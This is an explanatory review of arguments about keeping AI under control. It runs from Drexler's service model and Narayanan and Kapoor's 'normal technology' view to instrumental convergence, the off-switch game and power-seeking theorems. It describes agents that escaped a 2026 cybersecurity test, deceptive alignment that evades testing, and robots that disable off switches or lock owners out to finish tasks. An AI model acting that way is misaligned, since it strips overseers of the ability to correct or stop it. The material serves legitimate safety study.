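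He set out the reasoning as questions and answers in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop. The steps are as follows.

1. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. In other words, they provide services.
2. AI services will become able to do the tasks that people do now, and more.
3. Research and development is itself a bundle of tasks, so AI services can take it over as well.
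4. AI services will then produce better AI services, including services for tasks that nobody had automated before.

AI services are comprehensive once they can develop a service for any new task. Drexler claims that a system with this ability already has general intelligence, although no single part of it does. For example, a hospital might want software to detect a rare bone disease. One service collects scans, another designs a neural network, a third trains it, and a fourth tests it against specialists' diagnoses. The hospital gets its software, and the four services move on to other orders. The system could in principle meet any request, although none of its parts makes long-term plans.

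For Drexler, AI improves through a development process that can be spread over many systems and many people. Many takeover stories assume instead that an AI must be a single agent improving itself to become vastly more capable. *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, a review of Drexler's report reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, uses the example of a superintelligent Google Translate. It might handle hundreds of languages and catch subtleties that native speakers miss, but it would still be a translation app, with no desire to take over the world or even to become better at translating.

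In a sentence quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo (2022), Drexler calls agents one class of service-providing products and denies that they are a "natural or necessary engine of progress". People could have very advanced AI without agents, so building them is a choice. Drexler's version is stronger than Kurzweil's because it allows for AI far beyond human ability and does not require anyone to merge with a machine.

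Language models only partly fit Drexler's description. His services are separate products, whereas one language model now translates, writes code and drafts contracts. Services that look independent may therefore run on the same model and share its flaws. But much of the use of these models is bounded in the way he describes, because the job ends once the model has answered someone's question.

Another difficulty is that people can connect services. If a company links a service that makes plans to one that spends money and one that starts new jobs, then runs the three in a loop, it has built something that behaves like an agent, even if each component would pass as a tool. Drexler described his framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the prescriptive part matters here because the design keeps AI bounded only if people choose to keep the bounds.

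### Whether buyers want tools or agents

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes on statistics and AI, expects them to choose otherwise. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he considers the proposal to confine AI to giving information, such as classifications and predictions, while humans approve and carry out every action. He argues that these "tool AIs" will lose to agents because agents are worth more to their owners and will be more intelligent.

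A small calculation illustrates the economic half of the argument. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and a person needs one minute to approve each. With a tool, the job takes more than three hours of that person's time. With an agent that does all 200 steps and presents the result for a ten-minute check, it takes a twentieth of that. A firm that approves every step will be slower and more expensive than a competitor that doesn't, unless the agent makes costly mistakes.

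The other half concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving a reward for good results. Branwen claims that all problems are ultimately reinforcement learning problems, and that agents can also learn how to learn. Unlike a tool that can only read the X-ray it is given, an agent that is unsure can order a second one from another angle, and over time it can learn which extra X-rays are worth ordering.

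This half of the argument is more doubtful. A language model gets much of its ability from predicting text, without taking any actions. That supports the view that tools and agents will specialise, with a large predictive model supplying most of the intelligence and people building an agent around it where they need one. But developers now follow the prediction stage with training on rewards, so the most capable models get some of their ability from each method. Branwen was probably too sweeping about where intelligence comes from, but closer to the truth about what people would pay for.

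Developments since then support the economic prediction. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling agents that write and run code. The laboratories are trying to make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book warning against superhuman AI. The agents have also become more useful because they can now reliably complete the longer programming tasks that Bengio and colleagues describe.

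That measures ability, however, and the estimate of almost a billion users includes both people who ask a chatbot for a recipe and people who give an agent access to their accounts. Neither the measure nor the estimate shows that agents are replacing tools. The website also makes a stronger claim, that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, so engineers cannot simply decide to build a docile tool. Sales of agents are not evidence for this claim, because they reflect what customers chose to buy.

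The popularity of agents is a reason not to rely on Kurzweil's "hopeful argument" from the market. In 2024 he wrote that each step towards superintelligence has to win market acceptance, which gives developers strong incentives to make AI beneficial. Buyers will reject an agent that visibly harms them, but they may pay extra for one that asks permission less often. Developers would then profit from removing the checks that keep a service within limits.

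Drexler's model can account for many agents. One that books a flight within a set budget and then stops is still a service with limits. An agent with access to a bank account, instructions to make as much money as possible and no end date is much harder to describe that way. It could be very valuable to its owner, and anyone who wanted to ban it would have to persuade people to give up the profits.

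## The view that laws, markets and engineering will keep AI under control

If buyers prefer agents that ask for permission less often, as Branwen expects, something besides buyers' caution has to keep those agents in check. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that ordinary institutions can do this. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely and rely on engineers, regulators and companies' reluctance to lose money, whereas LeCun in 2026 took comfort in the limits of today's systems.

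Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked about the word in 2026, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan answered that it did not mean mundane, and that he expected a transformation perhaps on the scale of electricity. He and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't claim to be certain of it. They also leave out military AI, because much of it is classified and it has dynamics of its own. This is a large exception, since a general who puts an AI in charge of weapons gives it the kind of power that they otherwise want to withhold from AI.

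### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the usual fear as a sequence in which AI becomes more capable, its capability brings it power, and people then lose control of it. Researchers who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which tries to ensure that a powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene one step earlier, by keeping capable systems from gaining power. For example, a program that could find every weakness in a bank's accounts could not move any money if the bank gave it only a copy to read. Narayanan told the technology podcast *Hard Fork* that power depends on both the system and the setting where people use it, and "that environment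 is something that we control" (quoted in *AI normal technology*, 2025).

They also question the comparison between human and machine intelligence. People have always extended their abilities with tools, so the fair comparison, in their view, is between an AI and people using AI. They grant that in chess the machine is so much faster that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think few real tasks are like that. When parts of a task need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate those parts with narrow tools and people keep control of the whole.

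Much of the essay describes what such control would involve. At one extreme, developers align a model and then leave safety decisions to it. At the other, a person approves every action. Narayanan and Kapoor give both a limited role. They largely agree with Branwen that requiring approval removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor takes the business. They also list methods between these extremes that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use, and monitoring can alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly. Circuit breakers can halt it at a set threshold. Access rules can limit it to the data and tools its task requires, and designers can make its actions reversible. A simpler and more reliable AI can also monitor a more capable one.

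Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on alignment partly because a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A marketer and a swindler may ask for the same persuasive email, but mail filters and browser warnings can still stop the swindle. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar defences against misaligned AI, because they reason that a well-protected computer is hard for either a criminal or an AI to break into.

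### Why badly controlled AI should fail early

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, organisations will give AI important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a machine that takes orders too literally would never get to run a factory.

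Narayanan and Kapoor support this with evidence that organisations are slow to hand over serious work to AI. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers could expand each round of testing only as far as was safe. They had also compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Even where mistakes did little harm, people were slow to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

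One of their own examples shows that this kind of screening works only if the trial resembles the real job. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs during testing had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

A system that behaves well because it is being tested would be even harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, known as deceptive alignment, and acknowledge that leading models had already shown some deception by 2025. They treat it as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and place defences outside the model that work even if it has fooled everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect detection to keep pace with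 deception, while more worried researchers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to evade detection.

Narayanan and Kapoor next argue that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. They compare four self-driving companies. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits. They think safety helped to cause these results. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four companies, in an industry where crashes are public and it is usually clear whose car was involved.

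They concede that social media turned out differently. Companies arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what users see, competition made the problem worse, and regulators were slow, in part because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. They also cite the garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where firms cut corners on safety because the harm fell on workers and customers. Regulation ended this by making the firms pay for the harm. The market argument therefore depends on the law wherever harm falls on outsiders or is hard to trace.

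Another objection is that an AI could be dangerous even if it made too many mistakes for the market to accept it as a worker. Nageswaran (2026), in *Do humans know when to stop?*, relays this argument from a *Financial Times* column by John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor. To replace a worker, an AI must be right almost every time over a wide range of tasks, but to be a large-scale danger it may need to succeed at hacking only about half the time. The following figures are invented and treat each step or hacking attempt as independent. If an office job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time, so few firms would hire it. An agent that breaks into any given computer half the time, and tries ten of them, has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

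In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered worries about hacking by arguing that AI helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems first and fix the flaws they find. By September 2026 they were less sure, writing in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that more capable agents might plausibly upset this balance and that the evidence already justified urgent action.

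### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider. They define a risk as speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further observation or research could settle the question. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and more measurements resolved the question. By contrast, an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent is mostly expressing the unpredictability of future events, so further observation is unlikely to settle the question.

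In this sense "speculative" describes the kind of uncertainty about a danger, which may be large or small. A 2 per cent chance of an impact was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund research on AI risks, monitor failures and protect whistleblowers. They object to basing drastic restrictions on estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model from which to calculate that chance. Experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

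The asteroid is an imperfect comparison because its path did not depend on what anyone did in 2025, whereas the risk from misaligned AI depends partly on which systems companies build and how they use them. Researchers could learn everything about today's models and still not know how those of 2032 will behave. Some of the uncertainty about misalignment is therefore of the nuclear kind, which more research cannot remove.

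They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit harm whatever its source. Like Kurzweil, they want AI in many hands, but for a different reason. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, a flaw in one model can expose everybody who depends on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They admit that releasing models openly could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They recommend releasing models cautiously and being ready to change the policy, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

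### Mueller's social and physical limits

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) an unscientific myth. The term usually refers to a machine that matches or surpasses people in all areas. The Internet Governance Project introduced an early version of his paper in *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024), and the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published the final version, *Artificial General Intelligence*, in December 2025. Mueller attributes the belief that AI could wipe out humanity to three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have desires and a wish to survive, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power.

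His argument about physical power adds most to the case. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* reports his view that an AI would need robots to act for it, and power and infrastructure to maintain itself, before it could get beyond human control. A data centre cannot provide these for itself. It is therefore hard to see how an AI could kill everyone next year and keep running, since nobody would be left to repair the power station. The argument is less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI does not need its own power station while its operators keep paying for electricity, and it can do a great deal of harm over an ordinary internet connection.

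Mueller also discusses an AI in a boat-racing video game that learned to circle the course collecting points and never finished the race. He attributes this to a badly designed reward, not to any will of the AI's own. He compares the AI to companies that obey the letter of a regulation while doing harm, and adds that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. Someone has to notice the problem first, though. The boat would be easy to fix by changing how the game awards points, but fixing a language model usually means training it further, which leaves the same doubt as before about what it has learned.

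Mueller trusts institutions because AI is many applications, each with its own laws and experts. The US Food and Drug Administration can oversee AI in medicine, and copyright law covers the copying of training data. These authorities know their fields, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour regulating AI sector by sector. But general-purpose AI spans many sectors, and a model can do harm before its developer has sold it to anyone.

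### Two predictions about human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both predictions can be tested. They follow from the pair's belief that human performance in these areas is already close to the best possible, because much of what happens depends on chance. The persuasion prediction also matters for control, since a supervisor has little control over an AI that can talk him into anything.

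Forecasting shows what they mean by a limit. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70 per cent, and judges score each forecast by the square of its error, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. Even a superintelligence could not average below 0.21, and a fairly good human is already close to that limit. But the example assumes that the human's estimate is close to the true chance. If an AI could find evidence that people had missed, it might learn that the event was 95 per cent likely, which would mean that part of what looked like chance was human ignorance.

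A fair test would put AI against trained teams, over enough questions for luck to even out. Beating the average entrant in a public tournament or losing to the best individual would not settle whether the prediction is right. Narayanan and Kapoor said it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities, which leaves some room for argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, disputes both predictions.

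A fair test of persuasion would ask people to give up something that matters to them. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay criticised a study in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that the cost was small and that people often give to charity without being asked, so the study is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. An engineer who would give £20 to a food bank after talking to an AI may still refuse to hand over a password.

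Small donations are still relevant, though. If an AI were far better than skilled fund-raisers at winning them, human persuaders could hardly be close to the limit in general. Narayanan and Kapoor would then need separate evidence that people are harder to persuade when their own interests are at stake. Without that evidence, it would be unwise to design a control system that relies on a human supervisor being hard to persuade.

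### The incidents of 2026

Like LeCun, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, blamed OpenAI's inadequate precautions rather than its agents for the July attack on Hugging Face. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he called the experiments reckless. He wrote in September that millions of software developers use similar agents every day with minimal trouble, but that OpenAI had added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released a large number of agents into a poorly secured environment. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

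Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, took a similar view. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident, and that talk of machines going rogue lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could have failed to prevent actions that nobody ordered.

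Newport also claims that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI and that language models are many innovations away from it. His account of the incident does not depend on this claim, which is a forecast about a fast-moving field. His view of the leading laboratories' motives is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. He thinks that belief in a race to superintelligence makes these laboratories careless, that they seem incapable of reforming themselves, and that others must therefore intervene. If he is right, ordinary commercial caution works least well at the companies building the most capable systems.

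In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but rejected the view, common among security specialists, that controlling agents is a solved problem. They called for more research on control, tools that make existing methods usable, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also wanted the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They still thought extra money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment.

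They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, before it is in wide use, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities develop, and so how quickly it could improve in a field such as hacking.

These admissions weaken the argument that systems will have to prove themselves on small tasks first. That argument depends on trials being safe, so that a bad system fails where it can do little damage. In July, the damage happened during a trial. The argument can still hold, but only if developers contain tests as carefully as live products, before they know what the system can do.

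Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that the incidents also support their expectation that trouble will grow gradually and give people time to react. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. This is evidence against the idea that the first sign of danger will be a catastrophe. But people would see the same thing if they caught only the clumsy agents, so the incidents cannot rule out that other agents hid their traces successfully. A warning also helps only if companies respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that whether companies will do so is an open question and a test of their framework.

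### Whether earlier technologies are a guide

Several critics object to the word "normal". Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about a view that seems to allow for machines that can replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the year before Mounk's interview, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. This settles most of the dispute about the word, but not whether the history of other technologies can show how people will control AI.

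Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford and formerly worked at the White House National Security Council, thinks such history gives a false sense of security because AI differs in speed and scale. In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, she adds that governments see little of what the leading laboratories are doing, especially with unreleased models, and lack the technical staff to oversee them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this criticism, since they had recommended more transparency and more government expertise. But it means some of the institutions they rely on still have to be built.

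The Effective Altruism Forum post raises a harder objection to the historical comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what work they would move to once machines do that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, just as factory workers now monitor assembly lines that do what earlier workers did by hand.

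The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not also learn to manage other AIs. If it could supervise more cheaply than people and seem to do it equally well, the market would tend to push people out of supervising jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor foresaw a constant temptation to let AI do larger tasks from end to end. They expected the added risk of accidents to hold companies back, though they had less reason to expect this after the summer of 2026.

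## The view that an AI given a harmless goal can still escape control

Circuit breakers, monitors and access rules work only while the system they restrain does not interfere with them. Since 2008, several researchers have argued that a capable AI would have reason to interfere even if its goal were harmless. They can accept most of what Pinker, Zador and LeCun say about machines having no lust for power, because their argument is about what a machine would need to finish its work.

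### Why a chess robot would resist shutdown

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm unless people design it carefully. His usual example is a robot that plays chess. If the robot picks whichever action leads to the most good chess, it will avoid letting anyone turn it off, because it can't play while it is off. In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that such a robot would also break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. He compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." He assumed only that the robot takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and he thought the argument applied whether engineers built it from neural networks or from hand-written rules.

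*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its usual form. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, first claims that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is close to Pinker's distinction between thinking and wanting. He then claims that some instrumental goals, meaning things an agent seeks because they help with something else, are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading. He points out that people fill in tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, though hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

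Staying in existence is the simplest case. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists. Resources are useful for a similar reason. Bostrom imagines an AI that only calculates the digits of pi. Its goal would have nothing to do with people, but more computers would let it calculate more digits, and computers need energy and materials that people also use.

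An agent also has reason to keep its goal. Omohundro's example is a book-loving machine that somebody persuades to burn books. After the change, everything the machine does works against its original goal, so a machine that foresees such a change has reason to prevent it.

Bostrom says that the argument applies only to an AI intelligent enough to recognise what would be useful, which excludes a spam filter. He also lists exceptions. An agent with a reliable adviser may not need to become more intelligent, and one that faces equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by seizing resources. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, though having many copies would also make it harder to shut down. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later paper by Omohundro, describes spreading copies over many places as a way for a system to protect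 itself.

### The coffee robot

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (*Scientific American*, 2016), Stuart Russell illustrated the argument with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. He wrote that the robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. He dismissed the Hollywood idea of machines that spontaneously turn evil as "just silly".

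Three years later, LeCun shared his and Zador's *Don't Fear the Terminator* online, and Russell replied in the comments with a small mathematical model. In it, a robot with no hatred, emotions or survival instinct gets a reward only for delivering coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that stops that person. Russell said that the best strategy for getting coffee then includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

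Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody switches the robot off before it delivers, and disabling the switch takes a little time, which costs 0.01. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it disables the switch, it gets 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A robot that picks the higher number disables the switch. (Below a 1 per cent chance of shutdown it would not bother, so Russell's "however small" is true only if interfering costs nothing.)

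A penalty for disabling the switch can fail just when the owner most needs the switch, because the robot gains more from disabling it as shutdown becomes more likely. At first the gain is 0.04, so any penalty above that makes the robot leave the switch alone. But suppose the robot has started knocking over furniture, and the chance that its owner will switch it off rises to 50 per cent. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.50 and disabling it 0.99, so a penalty of 0.1, which was enough before, no longer stops the robot.

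Designers could make the penalty enormous, which would protect the switch but wouldn't stop the robot from locking the kitchen door. If locking the owner out lowers its expected score by 0.02, the robot can still expect 0.98, which is more than 0.95. The designers can also penalise locking doors, then hiding the remote control, then waiting until the owner is asleep. Omohundro thought this approach hopeless for a very capable machine, because it would treat each barrier as another problem to solve.

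Subtracting points for anything that makes shutdown less likely would also punish a robot for working quickly and spilling nothing, which nobody wants. The designers would have to define which ways of avoiding the switch are illegitimate, including tricks they have not thought of. They can do this for a kitchen robot with one arm and three possible actions, but not for an agent that has an internet connection and can write its own programs, because nobody can list all its options.

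### LeCun's replies

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine yet stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

One objection was that self-preservation ends with the task. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on, and its owner can turn it off. This is right about many jobs, and it is a good reason to give AI short ones. Bostrom had discussed a harder case in a footnote, in which an AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish, then use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less than the last, but if there were no penalty for checking and the AI had nothing better to do, it would never stop. A small penalty for using time or electricity would end the checking, so the example mostly shows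 that designers should include one. Other jobs, such as running a company's advertising, have no natural end. Even the coffee robot has a reason to avoid shutdown until it delivers, and its owner might want to stop it before then.

LeCun also wrote that designers would put safeguards into a robot's objective, just as they put brakes in cars. The penalties above are safeguards of this kind, and they would make a robot of limited ability much safer. Unlike a car, though, a more capable machine that searches through plans might look for ones in which its safeguards don't work, as Byrnes warned about LeCun's own design.

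Zador added that attacking people would be a poor way to get coffee, because people fight back. He wrote that a robot too powerful for people to threaten would have other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that this was one of the outcomes he was trying to avoid. Zador had been answering the fear of a killer robot, but a robot that nobody could ever switch off meets the definition of a loss of control even if it kills no one.

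LeCun's third reply was that people can correct objectives. He said that parents and laws shape what humans want, and that shaping what a machine wants should be easier because engineers can change its program directly. The two men then argued over Facebook, where LeCun worked. Russell said its past practice of maximising clicks proved that clever people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing so years earlier, and that this showed people notice bad effects and fix them. Both were right about Facebook. But the software that chose posts for its users could not predict that engineers might change its objective, and could not stop them. According to Bostrom, a more capable agent would have a reason to stop them.

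The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler dispute that reason in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to do what its goals require. This is plausible for an agent that changes its own mind, but less reassuring when someone else plans to change its goal. If the coffee robot learns at nine o'clock that its owner will reprogram it at ten to make tea, it still chooses its actions at nine by how much coffee they will bring, and by that measure it should lock the door to keep its owner out.

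LeCun also wrote that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, would try to dominate others. The orangutan does show that an intelligent creature need not grab everything that might be useful to it, but not that a machine built to get the highest possible score would behave the same way. He added that no AI system of 2019 was autonomous, since engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task. That was a fair description at the time, but it does not fit today's agents.

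(He also proposed building specialised AIs to stop dangerous ones, which depends on whether AIs can check one another.)

By the end, the two sides disagreed less about the logic than about how likely designers were to make a mistake. Bengio, who was moderating, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was unwilling to risk humanity's survival on the remaining 0.1 per cent.

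### A machine that is unsure what people want

Instead of a longer list of penalties, Russell proposed in his 2016 article that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values. It should start out uncertain about what those values are and learn about them by watching what people choose. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell wrote with three colleagues, applies this idea to the off switch. It describes a robot that is considering an action and has three options. The robot can act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene, announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off.

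Suppose the robot is considering booking a holiday for its owner. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner would love the trip, worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that the owner would hate it, worth −10. The owner knows which is true. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

| The robot's choice | Owner would love it (60%) | Owner would hate it (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
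| Ask first | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking first is worth three times as much as booking at once, because the owner stops the trip only when it would be a bad one. So the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, even without a penalty for tampering. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

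The robot has to treat the off switch as information. If it thought of a shutdown as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting would only risk losing a good trip, so it would never prefer to wait. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a robot's goals so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

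The result weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If it is sure that the trip is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it books at once or asks an owner who never errs, so it gains nothing by asking. If the owner mistakenly cancels one good trip in ten, asking is worth only 9, and the robot does better by booking without asking.

The owner's mistakes matter less when the robot has real doubts. Suppose the owner misjudges good and bad trips alike with probability *e*. In the first example, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, so the robot would still ask an owner who was wrong 39 per cent of the time. In general, if the stakes are equal on both sides and the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it will ask only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will therefore defer only to a person who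 is wrong in less than 1 per cent of decisions.

People would sometimes want an AI to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone, where it would be irresponsible to let the child switch the car off. But a very capable AI might consider all of humanity about as unfit to control it as the toddler is to control the car. Whether it was right or overconfident, it would have a reason to disable the switch.

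They also derive a formula for a more realistic kind of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The robot's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is then

σ² × (how strongly the person's permission depends on the action's true value) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

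The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks if the person's decisions have little to do with whether the action is good. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. Waiting is best when the first term is larger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later dropped the bell curve and this model of error, and found that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

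Designers can't just make a robot as unsure as possible. A robot that has no idea what its owner likes will also propose useless holidays, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when it has more options. They also note that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from the off switch. If it could find out some other way, it might disable the switch first, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

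The game is a hard test of the service argument because it assumes the disputed premise, that the robot has no will of its own and aims only to do what its owner would want. The robot still takes away the owner's control if it is confident enough and thinks the owner makes mistakes. Developers also could not simply write this aim into a language model, because a language model picks up its aims in training.

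### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The argument so far has relied on examples, and a sceptic could say that Russell and Omohundro chose goals that suited their case. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what is true of most goals. They consider a machine in a world with a finite number of situations, or states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. They define the machine's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could collect from there across many reward functions. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because most goals are out of reach.

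The core of the proof is swapping the rewards for different outcomes. Suppose a robot can end up in one of three states and stay there for ever: switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. If a reward function gives the highest reward to being off, swapping its rewards for "off" and "kitchen" produces a function that gives the highest reward to the kitchen. The same works for the garden. So every reward function that makes shutdown best has one partner that makes the kitchen best and another that makes the garden best, and shutdown is best for only a third of reward functions. If the robot could end up in a thousand other states, shutdown would be best for about one reward function in a thousand.

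Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If the player runs into a ghost, the game ends, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score. They conclude that a machine of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. Because the result follows from the structure of the environment, it answers the objection that people fear AI only because they imagine it to be like themselves.

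The theorem about avoiding shutdown applies to machines that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. A machine that maximises only the reward from its next step has no tendency to avoid shutdown, so LeCun's point about short tasks still holds. The theorems also assume that the machine acts optimally, and Turner and colleagues say that trained systems rarely do. Even the optimal action does not always bring more power, since in one small environment they describe, the action that brings more power is best for only a third of reward functions.

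The word "most" needs care because it comes from counting all the ways of assigning the same numbers to different states, as if each were equally likely. Developers don't choose goals at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that nobody yet understands formally when a power-seeking machine would take power away from others, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI will seek power.

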